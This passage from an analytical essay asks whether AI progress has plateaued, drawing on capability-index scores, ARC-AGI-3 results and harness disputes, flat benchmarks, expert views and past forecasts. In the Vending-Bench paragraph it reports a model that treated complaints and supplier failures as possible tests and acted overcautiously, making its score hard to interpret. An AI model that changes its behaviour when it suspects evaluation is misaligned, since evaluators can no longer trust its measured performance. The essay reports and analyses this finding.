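| April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | 127.6 | 123.0 to 128.8 |
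| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

The nearest thing to a plateau came in the 13 months after GPT-4's release, when the top score rose by only 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. It then rose by 15 points in eight months. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while the second-longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months.

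Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models were released, so they may not explain all of it. Of the three other measures Epoch AI tested, METR's time horizon accelerated in October 2024. Tech Jack Solutions reports that one of the four measures showed no acceleration.

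The trend hadn't slowed by November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thezvi gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 173.4, a gain of about 19 points a year since GPT-5. The rate is uncertain because this score comes from a later edition of the index, which raised GPT-5.1's score from 149.6 to 151. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* shows that the model ranked first when OpenAI released it in November 2025 and later fell to joint 70th of 247.

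These figures are strong evidence that measured improvement hasn't ended. But like the progress of Byrnes's chess engines, they can't show whether some important ability will always be missing, because the index reduces each model to one number and covers only what existing benchmarks test.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is more useful for that question because ARC Prize designed it to test an ability that people had and models lacked. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when ARC Prize released the test in March 2026.

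ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* put the record score at 1.5% around the start of June. The record had reached 30.2% by 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Astra raised it to 62.7% in September, and Fable 5.2 reached 79% in November. A change to the test may explain part of the early rise, because around June ARC Prize revised its standard prompt to invite models more explicitly to carry information from one move to the next.

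Memory also explains the difference between Astra's two best scores. With ARC Prize's standard software, or harness, a model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Astra's best score with that harness was 99.9%, and its scores varied little from medium reasoning effort upwards, where the lowest was 98.4%.

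The companies had already argued about this in the summer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in an official test that discarded its reasoning after every action. The Decoder reports that OpenAI reran the test with the reasoning retained and claimed a better score than Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize replied that fair comparisons required a common set-up.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reports that ARC Prize also revised five metrics after Astra's launch. The title is too strong, since neither harness, as ARC Prize describes them, gives the model the rules of a game or a way to win. The standard score is better for comparing companies. The score from the other harness is a better guide to what a finished product can do, because that harness lets the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next, as a person playing a game does.

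Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a shorthand it had developed, and used them to plan. Those rules are a world model in LeCun's sense, though of a very small world. The result is also relevant to whether models lack direction, because Astra had to work out each game's goal. That is harder than pursuing a stated goal, but the games' designers still chose the goals, rather than Astra.

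A claim that language models couldn't learn an unfamiliar game would therefore have been disproved about six months after the test appeared. The result doesn't show that the models meet ARC Prize's definition of AGI, which is the ability to acquire any skill as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize bases the official score on unpublished games, but it also publishes demonstration games, so developers can train models for the format.

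By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100% on the test and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1%, which left little room for improvement. These scores probably used the more generous harness, since Fable 5.2's score in *Results* matches the one it got with that harness. On the much older ARC-AGI-1, five recent models all scored 98.5%. Scores that level off near 100% show only that the test can no longer measure improvement. High scores on an old test can also hide large differences in ability. For example, a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3.

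### Scores that didn't rise

Some scores have stayed flat well below the maximum. On two medical benchmarks, Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower than earlier Claude models, with 60% on HealthBench, down from 62%, and 64% on PhysicianBench, down from 68%. Anthropic attributed the PhysicianBench drop to noise. Fable 5.2 also scored 85.6% on ProgramBench, below the 91.2% scored by Claude Opus 5.5, which was released in September.

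It also did poorly on Vending-Bench, the simulated vending business. Andon Labs reported that the model treated customer complaints and supplier failures as possible tests, ordered in small quantities, paid 40% more for stock and had trouble with memory. A cautious model that recognizes a test may score badly without being less able, so the score is hard to interpret. The memory problems are more worrying because earlier models had also lost track of orders.

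A legal benchmark looked like a better candidate for a lasting weakness, because the best Claude score on it rose only from 6.4% to 7.2%. But a few days later, OpenAI claimed in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its pass rate on a similar set of legal assignments was more than double Fable 5.2's. Scores that barely rise across one company's models may reflect what that company trained them to do.

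Factual reliability has improved more slowly than one might expect from the top scores in mathematics. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Carbon led a new version of AA-Omniscience with 54 on a scale from −100 to +100. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model with 70% right and 16% wrong would score 54.

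Other gains were large. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test based on freelance projects, while earlier leading models scored between 18% and 21%. On RoboDojo, which tests how well a model controls a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. The RoboDojo result matters here because LeCun had pointed to robots as an example of what language models can't do. However, Anthropic ran the test itself, and a simulation is much more orderly than a real setting such as a kitchen.

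Models can also improve by getting cheaper. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, for less than a third of the cost. A chart of the highest scores would show the modest gain in score but not the larger improvement in cost.

### What experts expect

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about three quarters of the respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question was whether scaling would be enough, so someone who expected another decade of rapid progress could still answer "unlikely". Many people nevertheless cite the result as evidence that progress is about to stop. Reasoning models were new at the time, so some respondents may have taken "current approaches" to mean only larger pretraining runs.

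The best-known researchers disagree less than their slogans suggest. LeCun says that scaling up language models will not by itself produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and says the field has returned to research, "just with big computers" (quoted in Transformer). His call for new ideas is compatible with current methods continuing to improve. Hassabis thinks existing techniques might be enough with some innovation, and sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

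Investors have put substantial money behind that possibility. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion, and so has Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who worked on AlphaZero and wants systems to learn by reinforcement without imitating people. Two companies working on world models, Fei-Fei Li's World Labs and Odyssey, raised $1 billion and $310 million. Unreasonable Labs, which combines language models with symbolic reasoning, raised $13.5 million. Together, the five companies have raised a little over $3.3 billion, about a third of what Epoch expected OpenAI to spend on research computing in 2025.

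The investments show that some well-informed people consider language models an incomplete route to AGI, but not that the alternatives work better. Odyssey's chief executive compared today's general-purpose world models to GPT-2. Unreasonable Labs says its system had an early success when it proposed a strong, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. Two *Transformer* journalists gave the same problem to Claude Opus 4.8 and thought its answer looked similar, though neither was an expert.

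### How earlier predictions turned out

People have said several times that progress had levelled off. In early 2024 there was some evidence for this, since the best models had barely improved on GPT-4 in a year, but progress resumed within months.

GPT-5 prompted another round of claims that progress had levelled off. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford described the consensus among testers he trusted as "meh", and the mathematician Daniel Litt didn't find it noticeably better at mathematics. On the index, GPT-5 was only three points ahead of o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier, but 24 points ahead of GPT-4. Steady progress can feel like none when it comes in many small releases. Testers were right that GPT-5 was a small step, but those who inferred that scaling had stopped working were wrong about what came next.

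In 2025 some sceptics still predicted that models would fail at video games they had never seen before. They also expected agents to improve slowly, because no collection of recorded actions is as large as the text on the web. Results on ARC-AGI-3 count against the first prediction, and the growth in METR's time horizons counts against the second. RLVR partly explains why the lack of recordings mattered less than the sceptics expected, since it lets models practise on tasks that a program can mark.

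Optimists have done no better at predicting dates. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which did not happen. The forecasters were wrong partly because they treated one skill as a whole job, or one company's practice as everybody's.

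### What would count as evidence of a plateau

If measured improvement ended, the index should show it, but only after some time. At 14 points a year, three months of normal progress amount to 3.5 points, which is close to the margin of error for a single model. A year without progress would be hard to explain as noise, but it could still be temporary, as in 2023. The evidence for a plateau would be much stronger if companies kept increasing their spending on both pretraining and reinforcement learning, the tests still had room for higher scores, and the cost of reaching a given score had also stopped falling. A company could flatten the curve without any technical limit by holding back its best models for safety reasons. Steady gains on new, harder tests would be evidence against a plateau, as they have been since 2024.

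To test for a permanent gap, a sceptic has to specify in advance the ability, how it will be measured and how much help the model may have. Byrnes's unfamiliar textbook would be a good test if somebody wrote one and kept it secret. METR's request for a useful new evaluation is another good test, and a robot that can keep house in homes it hasn't seen would test LeCun's view. If scores on such tasks stayed near zero while the index rose by another 30 or 40 points, the case for a gap would be strong. Success would count against a gap, particularly if the developers hadn't trained the model on close imitations of the test.

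The narrowest version of premise 5 may never be tested, because that would require a much larger model than GPT-4.5, trained with little or no reinforcement learning. In Epoch's data, GPT-4.5 was the last model to set a record among those without reasoning training, in February 2025, and the leading companies have had little reason to build another.
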